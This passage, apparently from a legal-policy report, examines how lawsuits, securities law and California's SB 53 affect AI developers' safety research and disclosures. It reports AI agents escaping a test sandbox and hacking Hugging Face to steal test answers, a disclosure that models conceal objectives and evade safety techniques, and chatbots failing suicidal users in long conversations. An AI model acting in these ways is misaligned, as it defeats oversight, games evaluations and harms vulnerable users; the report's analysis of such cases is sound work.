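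Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Meta asked Williams to reconsider. She refused in January 2026 and told the company that it couldn't use "sleight of hand" to recharacterise the messages (Curley, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*, 2026).

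A week later Peter Kang, the federal magistrate judge handling discovery in the California lawsuits, reached the opposite conclusion about the same four documents. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, quotes his reasoning at length. Kang agreed that a company can't keep its lawyers' advice secret if they told it to destroy evidence, but he didn't think that had happened.

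The first two documents concerned the proposal for a study called MYST. Staff had discussed changing the proposal's wording but didn't, and earlier drafts still existed. In the third, Kang found that the messages Meta had blacked out didn't mention changing any evidence, and that the record showed at most a discussion with lawyers about redesigning MYST. Staff did alter the slides in the fourth document, but Meta had kept the old versions. Kang let Meta withhold the messages but ordered it to hand over the earlier drafts and slides so that the plaintiffs could compare them with the later ones. He wrote that his ruling would lose its basis if the earlier versions turned out not to exist.

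The state attorneys general again challenged Meta's privilege claims over a slide deck that in-house lawyers had wanted to change. In an order dated May 18 and made public in June, Kang again required Meta to produce the original slides but not the lawyers' messages, which remained privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

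Kang attributed part of the disagreement to the law, since federal courts in California define the exception differently from courts in the District. The judges also had different evidence. Kang considered sworn statements in which employees denied destroying anything. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice complained in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) that Williams refused to consider such statements. But the main difference was that the judges looked for different kinds of wrongdoing. Kang asked whether Meta had destroyed or irreversibly altered evidence. For Williams it was enough that lawyers had told researchers to change their work to limit the company's liability in a pending case.

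The business groups object that almost any advice about legal risk makes a plaintiff's case harder to prove, so Williams's approach would leave very little of it protected. They cite a guide for corporate lawyers called *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* to show that such advice is ordinary. They have a point about the breadth of her reasoning. Their example is also decent evidence that lawyers at many companies tell employees to be careful what they write down.

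On July 16, 2026, the District's highest court denied Meta's petition because Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error", in the words of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). Meta could win only by showing such an error, which is a demanding standard, so the denial leaves her order in place without showing that the higher court agreed with her.

A state court in Los Angeles came closest to addressing studies that companies never run. In a ruling of January 15, 2026, quoted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, it held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of a client's future research, how to characterise it and whether to publish it. The privilege applies unless the company destroys evidence about the research or conceals it in litigation. Plaintiffs may comment on the research and on the fact that the company didn't publish it, but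 they can't see the legal advice that may have led to that decision.

Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal trial judge in California, took a narrower view of privilege in August 2026, when Meta tried to stop Sattizahn from testifying about its lawyers. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which isn't privileged. She would still judge each message separately, and she found one document fully protected. She explained that if a lawyer had told a researcher to turn report A into report A1, the instruction might stay secret, but the researcher could tell the jury what was in A. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on headsets was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

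Suppose a researcher at an AI company proposes to study whether months of chatbot use make teenagers more anxious, and a lawyer messages her to drop the idea. Kang's test wouldn't help a plaintiff, because a study that was never written has no earlier drafts. In Los Angeles, the plaintiff could point out that the company never did the study but couldn't find out why. Gonzalez Rogers might treat the lawyer's message as business advice and let the jury hear it. Williams might also let the jury hear it if the company was already being sued over the same harm. Whether anyone outside the company reads the message could depend on where the plaintiff sues.

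### Verdicts and a settlement

Meta lost two jury trials in March 2026. In one, New Mexico jurors ordered it to pay $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. State investigators had created accounts posing as children and recorded how adults approached them, so the state could show much of the danger without Meta's research. Internal documents mattered more for showing what the company knew while it was reassuring parents. By August the case had produced a judgment of nearly $1 billion, according to the privacy group EPIC.

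A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a lawsuit brought by a young woman over what she described as a childhood addiction to Instagram and YouTube. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. Her lawyers relied on internal research because they had to persuade the jury that the companies knew or should have known about the risk. One study they used, a survey of teenagers and parents called MYST, had found that parental supervision did little to curb compulsive use, which undercut the idea that parents could solve the problem with the tools Meta gave them.

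The states' own trial opened in Oakland on August 18. Their lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to mental health, and Meta called its safety practices best in class (Law360, *'Profits Won'*). A week later, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, denied that lawyers' changes to a report on teenagers' safety were a cover-up (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*). He also testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*).

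Keeping the data from Mosseri could have helped Meta under punitive damages rules like California's, but he could have ordered a fix if he had seen it. His testimony doesn't establish why employees limited what he saw, and they may just have thought he was busy.

Meta settled the next day. It agreed to pay $12 billion over ten years, and another $5 billion if YouTube, TikTok and Snap reach similar settlements, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The unconditional $12 billion averages $1.2 billion a year, about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue.

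The settlement covers 47 states and the District of Columbia, so the case in which Williams ruled may never go to trial. New Mexico isn't part of the settlement, and Texas made a separate agreement. The two deals could cost Meta a total of about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The multistate deal still needed court approval when the states announced it, and it leaves thousands of lawsuits by individuals and school districts unresolved.

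Some of the settlement's terms make it harder for Meta to avoid learning about its users. Sattizahn had told senators that the company preferred to limit its knowledge of underage users because removing them would hurt its business. Meta must now use "robust" methods to detect users under 18, and find and remove children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. None of the terms California announced requires Meta to continue the kind of research that started the affair, on whether its products harm teenagers' mental health.

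### Lessons that AI companies could draw

After the March verdicts, some observers warned that AI companies would conclude it is safer not to study how their products affect people. Meta's experience could lead companies to that conclusion. Meta paid researchers to look for harm, one employee leaked their work, the states investigated, and the company eventually promised $12 billion. EPIC notes that the states' claims relied heavily on internal research and communications.

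That reading leaves out part of the states' case, which accused Meta of misleading the public about the dangers as well as designing harmful products. Research is most damaging to a company that has publicly said the opposite. If Meta had published the slide about teenage girls in 2019 and changed Instagram in response, the states would have found it much harder to argue that the company hid the problem, though individual users could still have sued over the design. An AI developer that publishes unwelcome results in a system card is therefore in a better position than Meta was, at least against claims of deception. The states also accused Meta of illegally collecting data from children under 13, a claim it could have faced even if it had never commissioned a study.

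Meta's experience is most relevant to research on how long-term chatbot use affects people. The harm is similar to the kind Meta studied, and a developer has little commercial need to study it. Outsiders can't easily do the research because the developer holds the conversations, so if its lawyers stop the research, possibly nobody will do it.

Tests of what a model can do are harder to suppress. Developers have published frameworks promising to run many of them, so a missing test may be obvious. Anyone with access to a released model can also run some of the same tests and publish the results. Developers need to know how capable their models are in order to sell them, so a lawyer who wanted to stop a benchmark of virology knowledge would face far more resistance from colleagues than one who wanted to stop a survey of lonely users. These protections are weaker for models that a company uses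 only internally, since outsiders can't test those without its permission.

The tobacco comparison fits most AI risks less well, because tobacco companies couldn't make cigarettes safe and stay in the same business. Their research could mainly show how much harm they were doing. An AI developer can often retrain a model or add a safeguard, so Hardy's reasoning applies mainly to faults the developer can't adequately fix.

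The two cases show that lawyers at large companies have given such advice, and two former Meta researchers say it changed what they could study. The cases don't show how often companies drop safety research, because plaintiffs' lawyers search millions of pages for the most damaging messages, and companies that let their scientists work freely seldom attract this kind of attention.

At both companies, lawyers gave the advice when people were already suing over the same kind of harm. When Hardy wrote his letter, smokers had been suing since the 1950s, and the four Meta documents all date from after the federal lawsuits began. Schwarcz and colleagues found a similar pattern in cybersecurity, where lawyers interfered more after a breach than before one. If AI companies behave the same way, legal pressure should affect their research on users' mental health before it affects their tests of whether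 models help people make biological weapons, because injured users are already suing.

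## What lawsuits against AI developers do with tests and missing tests

In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Plaintiffs filed 30 more on September 2, 2026. Most of the lawsuits concern OpenAI's ChatGPT. Plaintiffs write their complaints before discovery, so they have to rely on system cards, blog posts, press reports and the user's own chats. Many of these complaints accuse the developer of ignoring what it knew and failing to investigate. These claims remain allegations until a judge or jury accepts them.

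### Google's research in the Garcia case

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 following months of conversations with the company's chatbots. She also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had built an earlier chatbot. Her complaint alleged that Google's researchers had warned about the dangers of such models, and that Google had declined to release the founders' chatbot because it didn't meet Google's safety standards. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* proceed, including product liability claims over the chatbot app and a claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product.

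If the allegations are true, Google looked for dangers, found some and held the product back, as a careful company should. Its research became evidence against it because the founders left and built a similar product, allegedly with Google's support. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury will decide in her case what Google knew.

### One week of testing before GPT-4o

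Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court in August 2025. Their 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after discussing it with ChatGPT for months. In their *First Amended Complaint*, filed that October, they allege that Altman moved up the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to May 13, 2024, one day before Google planned to present its Gemini model. They say that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests into one week to meet the date, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming.

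The Raines took the one-week figure from press reports, and their most damaging quotation comes from an unnamed employee, who said OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Discovery would have to confirm both. Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, also blames an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in his *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025), and the *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the one-week claim. One decision about a test schedule can therefore become evidence in every suit over the same model.

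It is harder to show that a longer schedule would have saved Adam. The Raines quote OpenAI's preparedness team as calling the process "squeezed", but they also describe that team as evaluating catastrophic risks. Three more months of tests on biological weapons would not have shown OpenAI how ChatGPT talks to a suicidal teenager. Adam also died eleven months after the release, and the Raines partly blame a change OpenAI made to the model's rules in February 2025, which tests in May 2024 could not have covered.

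The complaint makes seven legal claims, and none is for failure to test. That fits California law, since the appeals court in *Valentine*, the breast implant case, refused to treat a missing test as a separate ground for suing. The Raines use the short schedule to support their claims that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly and didn't warn people about it. It also helps them portray the company as reckless, which matters for punitive damages.

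### Single messages and long conversations

The Raines make a more specific criticism of how OpenAI tested the model. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5, a later model, that included scores for GPT-4o on two kinds of test. In the older kind, a tester sends the model one harmful request and records the answer. The newer kind uses conversations with several exchanges. At handling requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on the older kind and 73.5% on the newer.

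The Raines infer that OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely on single messages before release, even though it had built the model for long conversations. They accuse the company of creating an "illusion of perfect safety scores". The 2025 card is only indirect evidence of what OpenAI did in 2024, and if the newer test also used harder requests, conversation length explains only part of the drop. Even so, this argument is much better than the one about the schedule, because the Raines can point to an affordable test that resembles how people use the product and that OpenAI later ran.

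The argument also suggests that relying on standard tests can be risky in court. A score of 100% is normally easy to defend, but if the model does worse on a more realistic test, a plaintiff can use the gap as evidence that the first test was too easy. So even a developer that cared only about lawsuits would have a reason to make its tests resemble ordinary use, at least where an outsider could easily describe the missing test to a jury.

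The Raines have this evidence because OpenAI tested an old model with a new method and published the result. A cautious lawyer might have suggested leaving GPT-4o out of the comparison. That would have kept the number from the Raines while they were writing their complaint, but probably not after discovery. Readers of the card also couldn't have seen whether GPT-5 was an improvement.

On August 26, the day the Raines first sued, OpenAI published a blog post explaining that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but much later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time". The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI either found the weakness in its rushed tests and released the model anyway, or learned of it in the following months and kept selling the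 product. The Raines don't need to know yet which is true, because either would mean that OpenAI had actual knowledge of the weakness before it published the post. If discovery turns up no evidence of early knowledge, they can still argue that OpenAI should have tested long conversations.

Elsewhere in the complaint, the Raines call the explanation about long conversations a "distraction". They say ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning at all, even in a first exchange, and that the real cause was OpenAI's decision to drop a rule requiring the model to refuse any discussion of suicide. This somewhat weakens their case about testing, because if the model was following OpenAI's rules, a better test might have shown only that it behaved as intended. The perfect score still wouldn't contradict them, because a test about instructions for self-harm probably doesn't measure whether the model directs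 someone to help.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility for Adam's death and argued that he had misused the product. It said his chat history shows ChatGPT directing him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). It also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online platforms from liability for what other people post on them. OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health tests before release (*OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" because OpenAI blamed Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to work (Carrier Management, 2025).

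The 100 referrals are important evidence about what ChatGPT told Adam, but they don't refute the claim about long conversations, because OpenAI itself says the model can point someone to help early on and fail later. What the company has said about its mental health testing may matter more as the case proceeds. To persuade a jury, OpenAI will have to explain what the tests covered, and the Raines can then ask for the records and question the people who ran them. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI's public statement on the case, discusses Adam's health and circumstances but not the testing.

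In late January 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the California state courts to handle the Raine case together with similar suits against OpenAI. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12 suits, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13. Murphy paused them until the courts assigned a trial judge. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o was inadequate. More plaintiffs have since sued, including three whose cases Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced in October.

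Coordinating the lawsuits makes testing records more important because lawyers in a dozen cases can share the same internal messages and depositions about the release of GPT-4o. This makes it worth searching for documents that would be too expensive to find for a single case.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

The Raines also cite OpenAI's own monitoring as evidence against it. They say its systems could analyse whole conversations for signs of suicide risk, and had recorded Adam using ChatGPT for an average of 3.7 hours a day by March 2025. The last photograph he uploaded before his death scored 0% for self-harm risk on OpenAI's moderation tool, although he had already discussed the same method dozens of times. On this account, OpenAI had the information but never combined it to recognise the risk. The lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada go further, alleging that OpenAI's staff did recognise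 a risk from the information they had.

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then herself. According to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account. She opened another, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

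Families of seven victims sued in April 2026, and 30 people who were at the school sued in September. They allege that OpenAI's investigators read the flagged conversations, concluded that she posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the police. The September complaints add that the department responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane, overruled them, and that Altman ratified the decision. The plaintiffs make that accusation "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it. Altman's alleged role matters because California allows punitive damages against a company only if someone senior was responsible. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that the investigators report to Kwon and that it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

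Flagging a user can weaken a developer's later claim that it could not have foreseen an attack. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It will struggle to make that argument about Van Rootselaar if its investigators did judge her a credible threat. It could still argue that it had no legal duty to call the police, or that the flag came eight months before the attack and on an earlier account.

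The plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman whose former boyfriend was allegedly stalking her, similarly claims that an automated system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and deactivated it, but that a human reviewer restored it. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had suspended the account on April 8, when it first learned of the situation. If her allegation is true, the human review made OpenAI's legal position worse, because a person saw the warning and overrode it.

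A developer might respond to these complaints by monitoring less, or by letting software ban accounts without anyone reading the conversations, but neither option is clearly safer. The company would ban more innocent users and miss more dangerous ones, and the next plaintiff could argue, as the Raines do, that it had the means to notice and didn't use them. OpenAI instead responded publicly to the first Tumbler Ridge suits by saying that it had strengthened its safeguards and that it notifies the police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible risk" to others. Plaintiffs will be able to hold the company to that promise.

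On September 18, 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in California to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits so that courts in British Columbia could hear them, arguing that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That is true of the police, the school and the shooter's doctors, but the evidence about OpenAI's decision is more likely to be in San Francisco. In British Columbia, plaintiffs can normally question only one representative of a company before trial, so a move there could also make it harder for them to learn who overruled whom. The province's premier, David Eby, wants to join the litigation on the plaintiffs' side. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported that he has accused OpenAI of walking away from mediation.

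### When developers' own warnings become evidence

In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a San Francisco court. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks for a court order, not compensation. Much of its opening consists of the defendants' own warnings about AI, and the groups say the defendants "are not wrong". The complaint quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying in 2015 that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about a 25% chance that things go really badly.

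The groups use these quotations to argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems. The quotations are weaker evidence than an internal test report. Altman's remark predates every product OpenAI sells, and a belief that AI in general might be catastrophic doesn't prove that a company knew about a fault in a particular model. A jury may still have little sympathy for a company that predicted a disaster and then sold the technology.

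The same complaint makes a more concrete accusation, that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI didn't discover this until days later. The platform was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Such a request doesn't accuse the company of breaking the law, but a company that receives one can no longer safely let software delete the relevant chat messages on schedule.

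Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen, two founders of Axios, think lawsuits will make AI companies less open. In their October 2026 column *Behind the Curtain*, they wrote that candour is "good for safety but terrible for litigation". They argue that the companies that warn most honestly create the most evidence that they could foresee the danger. They expect companies' top lawyers to push for milder language and call this "the rational legal move".

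In its defence, a developer can point to its warnings as proof of care. Its lawyers would say that it talked about the dangers often and worked hard to protect users. This defence requires that the developer did work hard to protect them. Adding a safeguard after a warning looks responsible, but releasing the system unchanged looks like the Ford Pinto case, in which Ford was accused of selling a car it knew had a dangerous fuel tank.

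Who received the warning also matters, because a parent whose child uses ChatGPT for homework learns nothing useful from an executive's essay about extinction. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe for children without telling users it could be dangerous. If OpenAI had published its findings about long conversations and put a clear notice in the app before Adam Raine died, the Raines' failure-to-warn claim would have been weaker. Staying silent about a specific danger can therefore hurt a company more than disclosing it, even if broad predictions about AI bring the company only trouble.

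A developer also gains little by softening warnings about widely discussed dangers, because a plaintiff can use other companies' system cards and published research to prove that a danger such as AI-assisted cyberattacks was foreseeable. Softer language would help more with faults that only the developer knows about, where openness does the most for safety. VandeHei and Allen predict what lawyers will do but give no example of one who changed a system card or stopped a test. Lawyers will probably start by changing adjectives, as they did when they edited forensic reports after data breaches.

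Some plaintiffs can show fault without a developer's disclosures. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that when a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. The same might apply to an AI agent that deletes a customer's files. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, expects courts that consider AI socially useful to reject strict liability for its makers. Plaintiffs would then have to show that a company was negligent in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Calo thinks negligence liability can still push developers toward stronger testing, as it has in computer security.

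### Dangers that investors need to know about

Securities law gives a developer a reason to disclose dangers that its product liability lawyers might prefer to leave out. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement that describes the main risks. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, buyers of the shares can sue if the statement got an important fact wrong or left out one that the rules required. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. If the share price falls when the truth comes out, the company may owe them the difference.

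Anthropic made its registration statement public on October 26, 2026. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

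That last disclosure shows why vague warnings don't always protect a company. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Facebook because it had described the misuse of user data as something that could happen when it already had. Shareholders could make the same complaint against an AI company that tells investors its models "could" one day deceive their developers when its researchers have already caught a model doing so. An AI company therefore needs someone to compare the risk section with its latest evaluations, and its lawyers have to read the bad results rather than avoid them.

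Section 11 also gives people outside the research team a reason to ask about tests. The company can't escape liability by saying it didn't know an omitted fact. Its directors and the banks that sell its shares generally have a defense only if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement was accurate. A director who never asked whether the models had failed any serious safety test would have trouble using that defense.

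The pressure is weaker once the shares are trading. Shareholders then rely mostly on Rule 10b-5, which requires them to prove intent to deceive or at least recklessness. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an omission violates the part of that rule on misleading statements only if it makes something the company said misleading. A developer that boasts about its safety record therefore takes on more risk under this rule than one that says little.

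Investors also care about different things from users. A danger matters in a securities case only if it would be important to a reasonable investor, usually because it could reduce sales or lead to fines and lawsuits. A chatbot's tendency to make some users slightly more anxious might not meet that standard unless many of them sued. Securities law also doesn't require a company to run any particular safety test, and shareholders would find it difficult to prove that a company failed to disclose a danger nobody had discovered yet.

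The disclosures may be broad without being very informative. Nolan thought Anthropic's were perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the filing played down the danger "quite a lot" and treated alignment problems as ordinary business risks. Both descriptions can be fair, because a long list of everything that might go wrong protects the company from investors' lawsuits, while a detailed account of one alarming test might frighten investors.

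Other potential plaintiffs can also read what a company writes for investors. Anthropic repeated its warning about insurance in an amended filing on November 10, 2026, and the advocacy groups quoted it in their complaint the same week. Omitting the warning would have denied the groups that quotation, but it would also have given future shareholders a stronger case if a catastrophic accident happened.

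## What regulators require developers to test and write down

Securities law can force a developer to disclose a danger it has found, but it doesn't require the developer to look for one. Legislators have recently written rules specifically for companies that build the most capable AI models. The American laws mostly require a developer to publish its own plan for managing severe risks and follow it. The European Union also sets some requirements for the tests themselves.

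### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law covers only catastrophic risks, so it does not address harms such as a chatbot giving one user dangerous advice about painkillers. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, and if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

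California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its use of outside assessors, but the bill requires no particular test. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. The developer therefore chooses the method, the pass mark and, to a large extent, the number of tests.

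When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, the results, and how much outsiders took part. It can put all this in a system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details if it explains why, but it must keep the unredacted text for five years. A plaintiff could still request that text in discovery. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

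The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to publish a required document, doesn't report a serious incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The law excuses a false statement that was reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, but it has no similar exception for a developer that honestly tried to follow its framework and failed.

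SB 53 also requires large developers to let staff who work on these risks report serious dangers anonymously, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. Because punitive damages in California depend on whether someone senior was involved, a company has a reason to keep bad news from its executives. The quarterly rule makes that harder, at least for catastrophic risks.

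### Cautious promises and narrow claims

SB 53 doesn't penalise a developer for leaving laboratory trials, like the eight-week study by Hong and colleagues, out of its framework. But if the framework promises a trial before every major release and one runs late, the developer has to delay the release, or amend the framework and publish a justification within 30 days, or break its promise and risk a penalty. It could avoid this problem by running the trial without promising it. A careful lawyer would therefore suggest promising only tests the developer is sure to complete, such as automated benchmarks, and writing that it "may" also conduct human trials.

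A company that promises less may still test as much, but the tests it didn't promise are the easiest to drop when a release is behind schedule. Their results may also stay private, because the published summary only has to cover assessments made under the framework.

The fine is probably too small to have much effect by itself. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford $1 million, and delaying an important model might cost far more. But a finding that the company broke the law would hurt its reputation, and someone suing for negligence could use it as evidence. A thin framework is risky too, since an expert witness could compare it with competitors' more demanding ones.

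KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a review by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain limits. A promise to stop work is the most expensive kind to keep, so the incentive would lead developers to weaken it. Competition would also explain the change, and the review doesn't establish that SB 53 had any influence.

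Keeping two frameworks could also help Anthropic legally. If a court accepts that SB 53 binds the company only to its compliance framework, Anthropic can set more ambitious goals in its voluntary policy without risking a fine for missing them. This could be good for safety, because a company might otherwise delete its ambitious goals.

The rule against false statements affects how developers describe results. A developer might write that its model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to make a virus, or that the model scored 56% on 322 virology questions. The score is easy to check and stays true even if the model later helps someone make a virus. The first claim is more useful to readers who want to know whether the model is dangerous, but the developer would have to defend it after an accident.

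The good-faith exception reduces this pressure. A developer can publish a broad judgment that turns out to be wrong, provided the judgment was reasonable when it was made. A company that had never tested for a danger would struggle to show that its reassurance was reasonable, so the exception encourages testing, but only by companies that intend to say something about the danger. Developers still publish broad judgments. Anthropic, for example, published a rating of the risk of sabotage in February 2026, after SB 53 took effect.

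Together, the two rules make it safest for a developer to describe past tests precisely and future tests vaguely. The first public accusation under SB 53 was about a promise that the two sides interpreted differently.

### The Midas Project's complaint

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop a model with that rating from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

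OpenAI denied breaking the law. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the new model's safety report. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that this model had not shown such autonomy, based on proxy tests and its experts' judgment, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

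Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty over this release appears to be public. OpenAI complied if its own reading is right. If the Midas Project's reading is right, OpenAI might still argue that its public statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith, but that wouldn't excuse the missing safeguards. Either way, a lawyer advising another developer could conclude that a loosely worded promise is easier to defend than an exact one.

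The dispute also shows that a developer's legal duties can depend on which tests it chooses. OpenAI based its defence on proxy tests it had chosen for an ability that nobody could measure well. A more thorough test of autonomy could have triggered an expensive duty that a less thorough one could not. There is no evidence that OpenAI chose its proxies to avoid that duty, but SB 53 does not prevent a developer from choosing tests for that reason.

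### A breach that SB 53 didn't cover

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability with their usual safety filters switched off when the agents hacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but this incident probably didn't qualify.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains why a developer may not have to report a security incident. The law lists four kinds of incident, and three of them require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes behaviour that a test was designed to bring out. KQED reported that this exclusion covered OpenAI's test altogether. The exclusion is narrower than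 that, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the models would deceive it. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of greater catastrophic risk would be harder to meet.

Jonathan Snow, a state emergency official, told a legislative hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI had disclosed the hack voluntarily and later asked California to strengthen the law, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

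Arnold and Llerena also point out that reporting rules can discourage testing. If a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company gains by skipping it or doing it less rigorously. SB 53's confidential summaries have this weakness. They cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a company that made no assessment would have nothing to summarise. The company would still have to describe in its framework how it assesses and manages that risk, but it writes that description itself.

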